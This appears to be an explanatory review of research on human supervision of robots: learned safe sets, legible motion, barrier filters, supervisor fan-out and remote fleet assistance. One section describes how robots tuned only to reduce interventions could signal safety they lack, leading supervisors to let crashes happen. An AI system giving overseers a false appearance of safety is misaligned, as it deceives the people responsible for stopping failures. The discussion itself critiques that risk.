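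The experiment did not establish that teams performed better with the Learned set, because McPherson and colleagues measured completed trips and collisions but did not report how the three sets compared on either. The missing collision counts matter most, because they would show whether the fall in false positives came with more missed dangers. Wider detours could also have reduced the number of completed trips. Each false positive was worth half a delivery, so the 5.2 that the Learned set prevented were worth 2.6 deliveries per trial. A team that lost more than that to longer routes would have done worse overall.

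### The model's predictions

The researchers used the second-phase interventions to predict how many false positives each set would produce. Each intervention marks a state that alarmed the supervisor. If the robots' set includes that state, a robot that has detected the obstacle may still pass through that state and alarm the supervisor unnecessarily. Otherwise, the robot will turn away before reaching it. The predicted number of false positives is therefore proportional to the number of interventions inside the set.

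Of the 440 interventions, 397 fell inside the Standard set and 115 inside the Conservative one. Dividing 115 by 397 gives the prediction of 29%. The 43 interventions outside the Standard set came after the robot had passed the last point at which it could have saved itself. In the model, these late rescues result from random error in the supervisor's judgement.

The figure of 220 for the Learned set is not a count. The robots turned at the estimated margin μ, the average value of the states where the supervisor intervened. Under a normal distribution, half of the interventions have values above the average and so lie inside the set. The model would predict one half for any supervisor, even if the estimator had badly misjudged their beliefs, because the average is calculated after the belief is chosen. The figure of 220 is 55.4% of 397.

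The close match between 55.4% and the observed 58.3% is therefore weak evidence that the researchers had identified what people believed about the robots. It gives some support to the assumption that roughly the same states alarm people when they watch a single robot in the second phase and when they supervise a team. The Conservative prediction is more informative because it depends on an actual count, but it was less accurate. The model predicted 3.6 false positives per trial, and participants made 4.7.

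With so few participants, neither match is a demanding test. If we treat the Standard average as exact, the interval for the Learned set runs from 20% to 97% of that average, so predictions quite far from 55.4% would also have fallen within it. The model predicted the order of the three sets correctly, but anyone who expects robots that turn earlier to cause less alarm would have predicted the same order without a theory of what supervisors believe.

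### Learned or simply cautious

McPherson and colleagues expected people to prefer the Learned set to the Conservative one. The Learned set produced shorter detours for 9 of 11 participants, so the robots could reassure the supervisor with less extra travel. But the preference ratings did not differ significantly from neutral (p = 0.8).

The researchers suggest that participants cared more about how easily they could tell what a robot was doing than about how far it drove. This is plausible, since both sets made the robots easier to understand. The questionnaire included a measure of interpretability that could have helped test this explanation, but the published analysis covers only trust and preference.

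The learned sets themselves also made a difference in preference harder to detect. They fell into three clusters:

| Participants | Shape of the robots' detours |
|---|---|
| 3 | Close to the Standard set |
| 3 | Close to the Conservative set |
| 5 | Gradual curves that began early |

Three participants had safe sets that resembled the Conservative one, so their Learned and Conservative teams drove in much the same way and they had little reason to prefer either. Another three had sets that resembled the Standard one, so learning barely changed the robots' behaviour and could do little to reduce false positives. Only the remaining five supervised a Learned team that drove differently from both alternatives.

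The clusters are the study's best evidence that a single boundary doesn't suit everyone. In a later summary, the research project behind the study also concluded that people may perceive safety differently from each other and from the designer (VeHICaL, 2019). In the project's 2018 summary, *VeHICaL*, Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues suggested that safe sets, "perhaps conservative ones," may well explain human reasoning.

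However, some of the variety may come from the estimator, which may be biased toward inferring that supervisors believe the robot is sluggish. A robot that follows the edge of a safe set computed for a sluggish vehicle curves early and wide, as such a vehicle would need to, and the cluster of five resembles this pattern. Refitting the same interventions with the slope correction would show how much of the cluster remains.

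The comparison also confounded whether the boundary was personal with how cautious it was. The Learned robots turned at μ, where the model predicts that half of the alarming states remain, while the Conservative robots left only 26% of them. Under the normal distribution, a Learned set would match that figure if the robots turned at about μ + 0.64σ. A fairer experiment would set both teams to the same predicted number of false positives and compare the length of their routes. If the Learned robots still took shorter detours, that would justify the extra effort of personalizing the boundaries.

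The Learned set takes considerably more work to produce than the Conservative set. It needs a session of interventions from every supervisor and a library of solved reachability games, while the Conservative set needs one calculation that works for everyone. In this experiment, the Conservative set also had the lowest false positive count.

Uniform caution can block usable routes in crowded spaces. If two round obstacles have a radius of 1 and their centres are 4 units apart, the gap between them is 2 units wide. Doubling each radius closes the gap. A robot then has to go around both obstacles, even if the supervisor would have been comfortable with it driving between them. McPherson and colleagues propose repeating the comparison with a more cautious baseline and a task in which efficiency matters more. The Learned set might well do better under those conditions, but nobody has shown this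 yet.

### Fewer interventions, but no clear rise in trust

The researchers predicted that fewer false positives would increase trust, but trust ratings for the Learned team were not significantly higher than for the Standard team (F(1, 9) = 1.86, p = 0.21). Scobee also says the data did not conclusively show an increase in trust or team performance.

This result doesn't show that trust stayed the same, because the comparison included only ten people, judging by its degrees of freedom. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average change is about as large as the standard deviation of the changes. The observed F value corresponds to an effect less than half that size, which would take about 45 participants to detect with the same reliability. McPherson and colleagues report no power analysis, the calculation that would have shown this in advance. According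 to *Have I Got the Power?*, most papers from recent conferences on human-robot interaction also reported none.

The researchers also treated false positives as a measure of trust. They wrote that needless interventions "indicate a lack of trust in the system" and that they would measure an increase in trust by a decrease in false positives. This makes part of their hypothesis true by definition, because the fall in false positives counts as a rise in trust regardless of how participants answered the questionnaire.

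Interventions have practical advantages as a measure. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of the methods, points out that researchers can record them without interrupting the task and sample them much more often than most questionnaires. A person who fills in a form at the end of a trial may also have forgotten a moment of doubt that their mouse click recorded.

But people's trust and behaviour often don't match. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation between the two across people was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised people's dependence on the automation. However, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites research that found a strong relationship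 as well as research that found a large gap.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 military aviators simulated flight tasks with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their trust after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. They handed over some tasks more readily than others, and were more likely to follow a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high. The report includes overriding automation, even when it is accurate, among the behavioural measures of trust it recommends for aviation, but its results are a reason to treat that measure with caution.

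Part of the difficulty, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* explains, is that two people can both decide to rely on a machine even though only one of them considers it trustworthy. The Berkeley experiment has a further problem because the safe set changed what the supervisor could see. The Conservative set gives participants almost twice as long to spot a robot that isn't turning, so they will probably make fewer false positives even if their opinion of the robots' sensors is the same.

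The false positive count is still useful on its own because it measures how often supervisors gave attention to a robot that didn't need it, the problem the researchers set out to solve.

### Who the results apply to

Twelve people took part in the experiment, but the analysis of false positives covers 11. McPherson and colleagues had decided to exclude anyone whose learned safe set extended beyond the true one, since robots using such a set would turn too late to avoid the obstacle. Because this rule removes overconfident supervisors, the results apply only to cautious ones.

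The exclusion rule is also weaker than the theory's assumption that the estimator considers only beliefs that do not overrate the robot. The library in this experiment included turning rates of up to 3 radians per second, three times the true limit, so a participant could overrate the robots' agility and still avoid exclusion if they wanted a wide enough margin. For such a person, the proof that learned sets eliminate false positives might not hold. Restricting the library to rates of 1 radian per second or less would have prevented this, and might have allowed the researchers to keep everyone in the study.

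The participants were also young, and their only experience of these robots was one minute at the keyboard and the second-phase trials. Professional supervisors might have more accurate beliefs, leaving less for a learned set to correct, and more consistent habits, which would make those beliefs easier to estimate. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared when people with different levels of expertise intervened while supervising a remote robot, and where they told it to go. It concludes that supervisors need both the freedom to step in and a robot that can ask for help. It did not fit safe sets to the participants, so it does not show whether experts' boundaries lie closer to the true one.

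The stakes were also low. Participants only lost some points for a crash, so they could let one happen to see what a robot would do with almost no consequence. Someone supervising delivery vehicles near pedestrians has much better reason to intervene at a 20% risk of a crash. Many more false positives would be sensible there, and a robot that showed its intentions sooner might be more useful than it was in the game.

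### Later tests

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the experiment. McPherson's and Scobee's dissertations both include it, but they report the same data.

In the most similar later experiment, described in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), 20 people supervised a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, as it explored an outdoor area. Each completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one in which the robot asked for help at a fixed threshold, and one in which a learned policy decided when it should ask. The design resembles that of the Berkeley experiment, which compared an unmodified system, a uniform rule and a learned rule. But the researchers varied the robot's requests for help, whereas McPherson and colleagues varied how their simulated robots drove, so the study can't confirm or overturn the 2018 result.

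In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, Zhang and Tron (2026) take a more direct approach to learning what a person considers safe. Participants steer a robot remotely and feel a force through the controls when their command differs from the one a safety filter would choose. They then watch a replay and mark how strong they would have liked the force to be at a few moments. The system uses these marks to learn two weights, one for the distance to the obstacle and one for the speed of approach, which together determine when the force begins and how sharply it grows.

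Zhang and Tron found in simulation and on hardware that this brought the forces closer to what users had asked for. Unlike a record of interventions, a replay lets people say how they want the machine to behave before it alarms them. However, the users drove the robot themselves, and the researchers aimed to match forces to preferences, so the results do not show whether a supervisor would intervene less.

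## Robot motion that shows safety early

A robot that turns exactly at its supervisor's boundary gives no sign that it has detected an obstacle until it reaches the boundary, just when the supervisor must decide whether to step in. McPherson identified this as a flaw in the 2018 controller and proposed that the robot instead choose motion that makes its avoidance clear well before that point.

### Motion as evidence

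The supervisor in this model is testing two hypotheses: the robot is unaware of the danger, or it is avoiding it. "Unaware" is the null hypothesis, which the supervisor believes until the evidence counts against it. The evidence in a motion *u* is its likelihood ratio:

Λ(u) = P(u | unaware) / P(u | avoiding)

The supervisor rejects "unaware" if Λ is at or below some threshold. As long as robots drive the same way whether or not they have detected the obstacle, Λ is 1 and their motion gives the supervisor no evidence about whether they have detected it.

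To calculate the ratio, the robot needs a model of what the supervisor expects under each hypothesis. McPherson uses the Boltzmann distribution. It was a poor model of when supervisors intervene, but here it describes an observer who expects the robot to keep its costs low and allows for some deviation:

P(u | unaware) = exp(−J_U(u)) / Z_U and P(u | avoiding) = exp(−J_A(u)) / Z_A

J_U is the cost that an unaware robot would minimise, such as steering effort plus the final distance from its goal. J_A adds a penalty for coming near the hazard. The normalising constants Z_U and Z_A make each set of probabilities add up to one. Calculating them means integrating over every motion the robot could make, which is impractical for most vehicles. But dividing one probability by the other gives

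Λ(u) = (Z_A / Z_U) · exp( J_A(u) − J_U(u) )

The constants depend on the hypotheses, not on the motion the robot picks, so they multiply every motion's ratio by the same positive number and don't affect which ratio is lowest. The exponential function always increases, so it doesn't affect the choice either. The robot only has to minimise J_A(u) − J_U(u), which means finding a motion that would be good for a robot avoiding the hazard and bad for one unaware of it.

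McPherson and Sastry (2021) first published this result in *An Efficient Understandability Objective for Dynamic Optimal Control*. Its main benefit is that planning expressive motion takes the same order of computing time as planning ordinary motion, whereas an earlier method for self-driving cars was too slow to run while driving.

As an example, suppose a robot has three ways past an obstacle.

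| Path | Cost if unaware (effort) | Penalty for nearness | Cost if avoiding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Narrow detour | 6 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Wide detour | 12 | 1 | 13 | 1 |

A robot unaware of the obstacle would go straight, and one that avoids it with the smallest possible penalty would take the narrow detour. The wide detour adds 2 to the penalty but lowers the likelihood ratio by a further factor of e⁴, or about 55.

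McPherson proves that if any motion would convince a particular supervisor, the motion with the lowest ratio will. The same motion is therefore best for both trusting and suspicious supervisors, though it may not convince the suspicious ones. The simplified formula can't predict whether it will, because it omits the constants needed to compare Λ with a threshold.

The proof also assumes that every supervisor has the same two cost functions in mind. A supervisor who believes the robot steers sluggishly would expect different motion under both hypotheses. The 2018 method could estimate that belief, but McPherson did not combine the method with the new planner.

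### How far to exaggerate

If the robot minimised only the difference, effort and progress toward the goal would cancel out. It would get as far from the hazard as it could and never deliver anything. McPherson therefore adds an extra weight, here called β, on the original task:

(1 + β) · J_A(u) − J_U(u)

A larger β favours efficiency over expressiveness. In the example, the robot takes the wide detour if β is below 2 and the narrow one if it is above 2.

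When the two costs differ only by a penalty for nearness, dividing the formula by β leaves the unaware cost plus 1 + 1/β times the penalty. With β = 1, the robot drives exactly as if the penalty were twice as large. Making safety evident then means being more cautious, a consequence McPherson does not discuss. This is much like the Conservative set in the 2018 experiment, which doubled the size of every obstacle.

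McPherson's robot replans as it moves and can raise β along the way, so it exaggerates its motion early, when the supervisor is still unsure, and drives efficiently later. In an example with one goal on the left and one on the right, the robot took three times as long to move a set distance to the right on the ordinary path as on the expressive one.

McPherson also applies the method to a vehicle that moves like the robots in the 2018 experiment. Adding a penalty for being near the hazard moves the vehicle's path slightly farther away, but the path still looks much like that of a vehicle unaware of the hazard. When the vehicle minimises the expressive cost instead, it swings wide enough to make it obvious that it is avoiding the hazard.

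McPherson computed these paths but did not test whether they convince people that the robot is safe or reduce interventions. The penalty discourages paths that come close but does not rule out a collision. McPherson leaves strict constraints to future work, so any guarantee of safety would have to come from something else, such as a safety filter.

### Legible and predictable motion

The idea builds on the distinction between predictable and legible motion, which Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) formalised in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect from a robot whose goal they already know. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly. If a robot arm reaches for the cup on the right of a pair, the direct path is predictable, but at first it may look like a reach for the cup on the left. An arc swinging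 out to the right is less efficient but more legible. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

McPherson's formula shows how predictability and legibility are related. Minimising J_A alone gives predictable motion, and subtracting J_U makes the motion legible. The two properties usually go together, because motion that suits the true hypothesis often suits the false one badly. But when the efficient motion is nearly the same under both hypotheses, predictable motion does little to show which one is true, and this is also when a supervisor most needs help telling the hypotheses apart.

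In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) tested legible motion on 18 people who filled tea orders with a robot. As the robot reached for a coloured cup, the participant worked out which cup it was and fetched the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional", which merely reached the cup without hitting anything.

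When the cups were close together, participants identified the right cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference. Even with the cups close together, the total time for the order did not fall significantly (p = 0.27), partly because some people looked back at the robot to check their guess. Twelve participants preferred legible motion, but they felt no safer with it than with predictable motion.

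The study can't show how much time exaggeration adds, because the researchers gave every reach the same duration. A vehicle already at its top speed can't speed up to make up for a longer path.

### Recent tests on robots and cars

*Legible Shared Autonomy*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), comes closest to testing McPherson's objective. In the study, people steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want to pick up and helps them reach it. If two objects lie in the same direction, users can't tell whether the robot has inferred the right one, so they keep steering even when it could finish alone. This unnecessary steering resembles a supervisory false positive. The researchers made the robot favour actions with a high log-likelihood under the inferred goal compared with the most easily confused alternative, which is almost the same quantity as McPherson's.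 In a simulation with 20 participants and an experiment on a physical arm with 15, users understood the robot better and put in less control effort than with standard assistance. However, the motion showed which goal the robot had inferred, not whether it had detected a danger.

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) found in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that the choice of message matters. Their 45 participants repeatedly walked past an oncoming robot in a hallway 2 m wide. The researchers measured how long before their closest approach the person and the robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance.

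| What the robot's motion signalled | Time before closest approach | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| A passing side adapted to the person (two versions) | 1.16 s and 1.63 s | 5.66 and 5.75 |

Signalling the destination did not help because the robot was obviously heading for the other end of the hallway, and people needed to know how it would get past them. Signalling a random side led to earlier clearance but no higher ratings than signalling nothing, so the better impressions seem to have come from the robot accommodating the person as well as from the clear signal. None of the passing-side versions significantly reduced discomfort compared with no signal, although participants thought one of the adaptive versions was less likely to bump into them.

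The timing measure has a weakness, because a robot that veers early creates clearance whether or not the person understands why. Participants gave similar answers for all five controllers when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going. In a second group of 45, who answered questions about an audio recording as they walked, the adaptive robots still produced earlier clearance, but ratings no longer differed. This suggests that expressive motion can help people coordinate with a robot without improving their opinion of it. The result is relevant to supervisors because their attention is often divided.

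Motion may also communicate less than words. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, showed 210 people videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. They answered correctly about 14% of the time when the robot gave no signal and 44% when it leaned, crouched or gestured. Lights raised accuracy to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%. Body motion did not increase trust and slightly reduced people's confidence in their predictions. The researchers had not optimised the movements for legibility, so a planner like McPherson's might do better.

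Braking early is a car's equivalent of turning early. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (Amann, Probst and colleagues, 2025) explains why the minimum safe braking is a weak signal to a pedestrian. If a car brakes just hard enough to stop in front of the pedestrian, the time gap (the car's distance divided by its speed) keeps shrinking until the car is almost there.

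The car from the braking example has a gap of 1.25 seconds when it begins full braking 25 m from the wall. The gap has halved by the time the car has slowed to 10 m/s. If the car brakes just as hard from 50 m, the gap starts at 2.5 seconds and grows as the car slows. Amann and colleagues built a planner that searches for braking likely to persuade a pedestrian to cross, but they tested it only in simulation.

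Unusual braking meant to inform pedestrians can make them feel less safe. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 26 people cross a virtual street in front of an automated car that always yielded. In some trials, the car braked smoothly and displayed its confidence as 90% or 20%. In others, it conveyed its confidence by slowing, speeding up and slowing again, more abruptly when confidence was low. Participants trusted the car less and felt less safe with the uneven braking, which some took for a system error. Because the display and the braking changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Most participants preferred the display, but seven preferred the motion.

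People can misread even ordinary yielding. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) reports that pedestrians sometimes thought a car had malfunctioned when it was stopping for them. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that large departures from expected motion can make a robot less predictable, and recommends adding other cues when its motion remains ambiguous. A wide swing around an obstacle therefore helps only if the supervisor recognises it as avoidance.

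### Looking safe without being safe

McPherson's objective selects the most convincing motion for whichever hypothesis the designer chooses, whether or not the robot is actually avoiding the danger. The proof that this motion will persuade any persuadable supervisor also holds when the message is false.

Robots like those in the Berkeley experiment have some protection against this, because a robot can't steer around an obstacle it hasn't detected. But a robot may swing wide around one obstacle and fail to detect the next, after the supervisor has taken the first manoeuvre as proof that its sensors work. A car may also detect a wall and start braking early, but with brakes too worn to stop the car.

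The protection disappears if a designer tunes the robots' motion only to reduce interventions. Suppose robots miss 20% of obstacles, and turn early in 90% of approaches where they have detected the obstacle and 5% where they haven't. When a supervisor sees an early turn, the chance that the robot has missed the obstacle is 1.4%. If tuning makes robots turn early in 90% of all approaches, whether or not the turn will clear the obstacle, that chance rises back to 20%. Supervisors who still took the turn as a sign of safety would rarely intervene unnecessarily, but they would let many robots crash.

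Some evidence suggests that people go by motion even when they have other information. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, participants on average rated the smoothly braking car as more confident than the unevenly braking one, even when the smooth car's display showed only 20%. However, Dragan and colleagues noted that people readily worked beside their robot even when its arm moved erratically, and suggested that the laboratory setting may have led participants to trust it too much.

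McPherson aims for appropriate trust, which includes making both faults and safety evident. One way to do this is to base the robot's motion on its current estimates. Liu and colleagues' robot moves clearly toward the object it predicts the user wants, so the user can see a wrong prediction early and correct it. When the prediction is uncertain, the robot leaves more control to the user. A supervised vehicle could similarly exaggerate its avoidance only when it estimates a high probability that it has detected the obstacle and can steer clear of it. That estimate could still be wrong, so the supervisor would need some evidence of the vehicle's reliability besides its motion.

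## What fewer interventions do for team performance

Reassuring a supervisor is worth the effort only if the team then gets more done or has fewer accidents. The Berkeley experiment did not settle this, but a flight-simulator study at Georgia Tech measured damage and mission time directly. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues compared an automated pilot that avoided danger by itself with one that relied on a person to keep it out of danger.

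### Two automated pilots

Participants sat in a mock aircraft cabin and played the role of an intelligence analyst, picking out armed enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels. The automated pilot flew a search pattern, and the participant could redirect it at any time by clicking on a map. Each enemy ship had a weapons zone around it, and the aircraft took damage if it flew inside. The Waypoint version of the pilot ignored these zones, so the participant had to redirect it around them, while the Collision Avoidance version avoided them on its own.

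The main paper reports 28 participants, aged 19 to 35. A companion paper, *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues), analyses the 27 with complete data, 22 of whom had no flight experience. Everyone flew with both versions and two others, at two levels of difficulty. The easier level had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the harder level had 20 ships moving at 15 knots and a more complicated search pattern.

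Unlike the learned safe sets at Berkeley, Collision Avoidance removes necessary interventions. A Waypoint aircraft heading into a weapons zone would have taken damage, so a participant's decision to redirect it was not a false positive. The study is therefore mainly evidence about what happens when a machine takes over part of a person's job, and only indirect evidence about the benefit of preventing needless interventions.

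It isn't clear that participants intervened less. On average, they redirected the aircraft least with Waypoint and one of the other versions, but the differences among the four versions were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). Participants could also click to inspect a ship as well as to avoid one, and the published analysis does not separate the two kinds of click.

### Control barrier functions

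The Collision Avoidance pilot used control barrier functions, another way to build a safety filter. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive where the aircraft is safe, zero on the boundary and negative inside a danger zone. For ship *j*, the researchers used

h_j(x) = ‖x − z_j‖² − D_j²

where *x* is the aircraft's position, z_j is the ship's position and D_j is the radius of its weapons zone. The filter limits how fast *h* may fall:

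dh_j/dt ≥ −α(h_j)

The function α is zero when *h* is zero and is usually chosen to increase with *h*. This allows *h* to fall quickly far from a ship but not at all at the boundary, so an aircraft that starts outside the zone stays outside.

At each moment, the computer takes the command û that would fly the aircraft to its next waypoint and finds the closest command *u* that respects the limit for every ship:

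minimise ‖u − û‖² subject to dh_j/dt ≥ −α(h_j) for all *j*

To see the effect of α, let *h* be the distance to the edge of the zone, and let α(h) = γh. If γ is 0.1 per second, the aircraft can approach the edge at up to 100 m/s when it is 1,000 m away, but at only 50 m/s when it is 500 m away. If γ is 1 per second, an aircraft flying at 100 m/s can head straight for the zone until it is 100 m from the edge. Both filters protect the same zone, but the one with the larger γ wastes less time and leaves less room to turn.

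Unlike the filter in the braking example, a barrier filter begins to restrain the aircraft before it reaches the boundary. It also doesn't need a grid of states. But the guarantee holds only if some command satisfies all the limits at once. There may be no such command if weapons zones overlap or ships close in from several sides, and there was none in a few of the runs with 20 ships.

### Less damage, longer missions

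With ten slow ships, participants took almost no damage with either version. With 20 faster ships, damage rose under Waypoint but stayed low in most Collision Avoidance runs. The extra safety made missions longer, by up to 20% according to *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group.

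Results also became more predictable. The researchers combined damage and time into a score from 0 to 1 and measured its interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the scores. The range was 0.163 with Waypoint and 0.057 with Collision Avoidance at the higher difficulty, and 0.083 and 0.069 at the lower difficulty. However, rare disasters barely affect this range, and the researchers attribute five outlying damage scores to failures of the barrier filter.

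The score also weights safety and speed equally, so reducing damage from the worst anyone suffered to none counts as much as cutting the longest mission to zero. Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that the safety benefit outweighed the delay under this weighting, but acknowledge that an uncrewed mission might call for a different one.

In a questionnaire, participants said they were satisfied with the automated pilot's contribution, but most found it uncomfortable and not easy to interact with. They filled in the questionnaire only once, after the last run, so their answers can't show which version they preferred. In interviews, they welcomed the help with avoiding ships but complained that the pilot was sluggish and hard to understand. Those who experienced a filter failure said they trusted the filter less afterward.

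The follow-up study adjusted γ to try to recover the lost time. It raised γ while the participant looked at the display and lowered it when they looked away, so the aircraft flew more aggressively when the participant appeared to be watching. The study had 21 participants, and this time the ships were stationary.

| Automated pilot | Average mission time | Compared with Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 229 s | – |
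| Collision Avoidance, fixed γ | 367 s | 60% longer |
| Collision Avoidance, γ adjusted to gaze | 241 s | 5% longer |

Both forms of Collision Avoidance almost eliminated damage, so the delay evidently came from cautious tuning and wasn't necessary for safety. But Jimenez Cortes and colleagues did not test a higher fixed γ, which might have saved as much time without an eye tracker.

### How many machines one person can supervise

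Preventing needless interventions has a more direct benefit when one person supervises several machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number of robots that a person can operate at once the fan-out. They calculated it from the neglect time NT, for which a robot works acceptably without attention, and the interaction effort IE, roughly the time that each interaction takes:

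FO = (IE + NT) / IE

Suppose a robot needs six interventions an hour and each takes 30 seconds. It occupies the supervisor for 3 minutes an hour, so one person could in theory look after 20 robots. If the supervisor also makes 12 needless interventions per robot each hour, the robot takes up 9 minutes and the fan-out falls to 6.7. Reducing the 12 to 7 raises it to 9.2, an improvement of 38%. (The 12 and 7 are close to the Berkeley averages per trial for the Standard and Learned sets, borrowed here as hourly rates.)

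Olsen and Goodrich recognised that perceived safety affects fan-out. One way to measure neglect time is to observe how long users actually leave a robot alone. Users who distrust a robot intervene much sooner, so the same robot has a lower fan-out. Some early interventions are justified, though. Olsen and Goodrich's users often noticed a robot wandering into a dead end before the robot detected any problem.

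The formula leaves out the time it takes to switch between robots. A supervisor who turns to another robot has to work out where it is and what it was doing, and Olsen and Goodrich thought this was probably the largest limit on fan-out. If switching takes 15 seconds each time, all three figures in the example fall by a third, to 13.3, 4.4 and 6.2. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) object that the measure assumes ideal conditions, in which an operator attends to robots one after another and false alarms don't matter.

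Several robots can also need help at once. If 20 robots need help at random times, and helping them all would take one supervisor's full time on average, about half of the calls come while the supervisor is busy. These calls have to queue, and the supervisor misses any dangers that can't wait.

A standard formula from queueing theory gives the share of calls that find all *k* supervisors busy:

P_k = (A^k / k!) / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^k / k!)

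Here *A* is the average number of interventions that would be in progress if a supervisor were always free. For a team of ten supervisors who must answer 99% of calls immediately, the formula gives much lower numbers than the fan-out does.

| Interventions per robot each hour | Fan-out | Robots per supervisor in a team of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 6 needed | 20 | 8.9 |
| 6 needed, 12 needless | 6.7 | 3.0 |
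| 6 needed, 7 needless | 9.2 | 4.1 |

The proportional gain from preventing needless interventions stays the same. In practice it may be smaller, because a busy supervisor has less time to worry about robots that are doing fine.

### Remote supervision of vehicle fleets

Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, used this formula to study remote supervisors who help automated cars merge onto a highway. A supervisor takes over only if the merging car and a car on the highway could both reach the merge point within a set time. The calculation assumes that each car accelerates as hard as it can, so a car with initial speed *v* and maximum acceleration *a* covers vt + ½at² in time *t*. The rule is cautious, and many of the merges that trigger it would have gone smoothly without help.

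The cars on the highway can reduce calls by sharing their planned paths and making room. In one scenario, with automated cars making up 30% of traffic, cooperation raised the share of calls a team of supervisors could cover at once from just over 90% to 99.9999%. This resembles the Berkeley strategy, since the cars drive in a way that avoids triggering an intervention. But here a formula triggers interventions, and the model doesn't include supervisors who step in because they feel uneasy.

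A later study applied the approach to real traffic counts. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, simulated one day at 1,097 merge points in three California counties. These are the results for Los Angeles County with 25% of cars automated:

| What supervisors watch | Most needed at once | Average in use |
|---|---|---|
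| Every automated car for its whole trip | 5,067 | 2,653 |
| Every merge | 38 | 10 |
| Merges that trigger the rule, with cooperating cars | 25 | 7 |

Across all scenarios, the approach needed over 99% fewer supervisors than watching every car continuously. Nearly all of that reduction comes from assuming that the cars need no human help except when merging. The rule and the cooperation then lower the peak number of supervisors from 38 to 25. A company would have to employ enough people for the peak, even though most of them would usually be idle. Sharing one team across the three counties lowers the number needed, and this reduction grows as the required reliability rises. The simulation leaves out breaks and the time people need between tasks.

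Commercial fleets already operate with few remote staff. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 robotaxis, or roughly one for every 43. With over 400,000 rides a week, that is at most 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride. The 43-to-1 ratio is not a fan-out, because the vehicles are not all on the road at once and the agents do not watch each one continuously.

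Outsiders can't tell how many of these interventions are necessary. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their remote staff intervene. None disclosed it, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Hickert and colleagues cite an earlier figure of one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles on average for Cruise's cars in San Francisco. The need for help may not fall steadily as fleets grow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes vehicles that keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as Waymo expands to 15 US cities and beyond.

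### The risk of seldom having to act

There is a serious argument against making interventions rare. A supervisor who often has to act must keep track of what the machine is doing, and stays in practice at taking over. If the machine almost never needs help, checking on it rarely turns up anything, and the supervisor gives more attention to other work. When the machine does fail, the supervisor notices late, has to work out what is happening and must then perform a manoeuvre they haven't practised recently. On this view, a few unnecessary interventions are worth accepting if they keep the supervisor ready for a real failure.

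The Georgia Tech study gives this argument some support. After each run, the researchers tested the participant's situational awareness with a question about the scene. At the lower difficulty, awareness did not differ between the two versions. At the higher difficulty, 19 of the 27 participants (70.3%) answered correctly after flying with Waypoint, compared with 12 (44.4%) after flying with Collision Avoidance (p = 0.014).

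Some participants also failed to rescue the aircraft when the barrier filter broke down. When the computer found no safe command, the pilot flew on into the weapons zone without a warning, and the aircraft took damage unless the participant redirected it. Agbeyibor and colleagues interpret the missed rescues as over-reliance. Partly automated cars can also fail without warning their drivers.

The awareness result is weaker than it looks because the questions differed. At the higher difficulty, the example question for Waypoint was how many enemy ships appeared. For Collision Avoidance, it was which quarter of the search area had the fewest ships, which may have been harder to answer. The filter's failures were also partly a design fault. The computer can detect when it has found no safe command, so the pilot could have sounded an alarm.

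Complacency also depends on what else people have to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. But when monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This finding offers little reassurance about people who supervise a fleet, because every other machine is a competing task.

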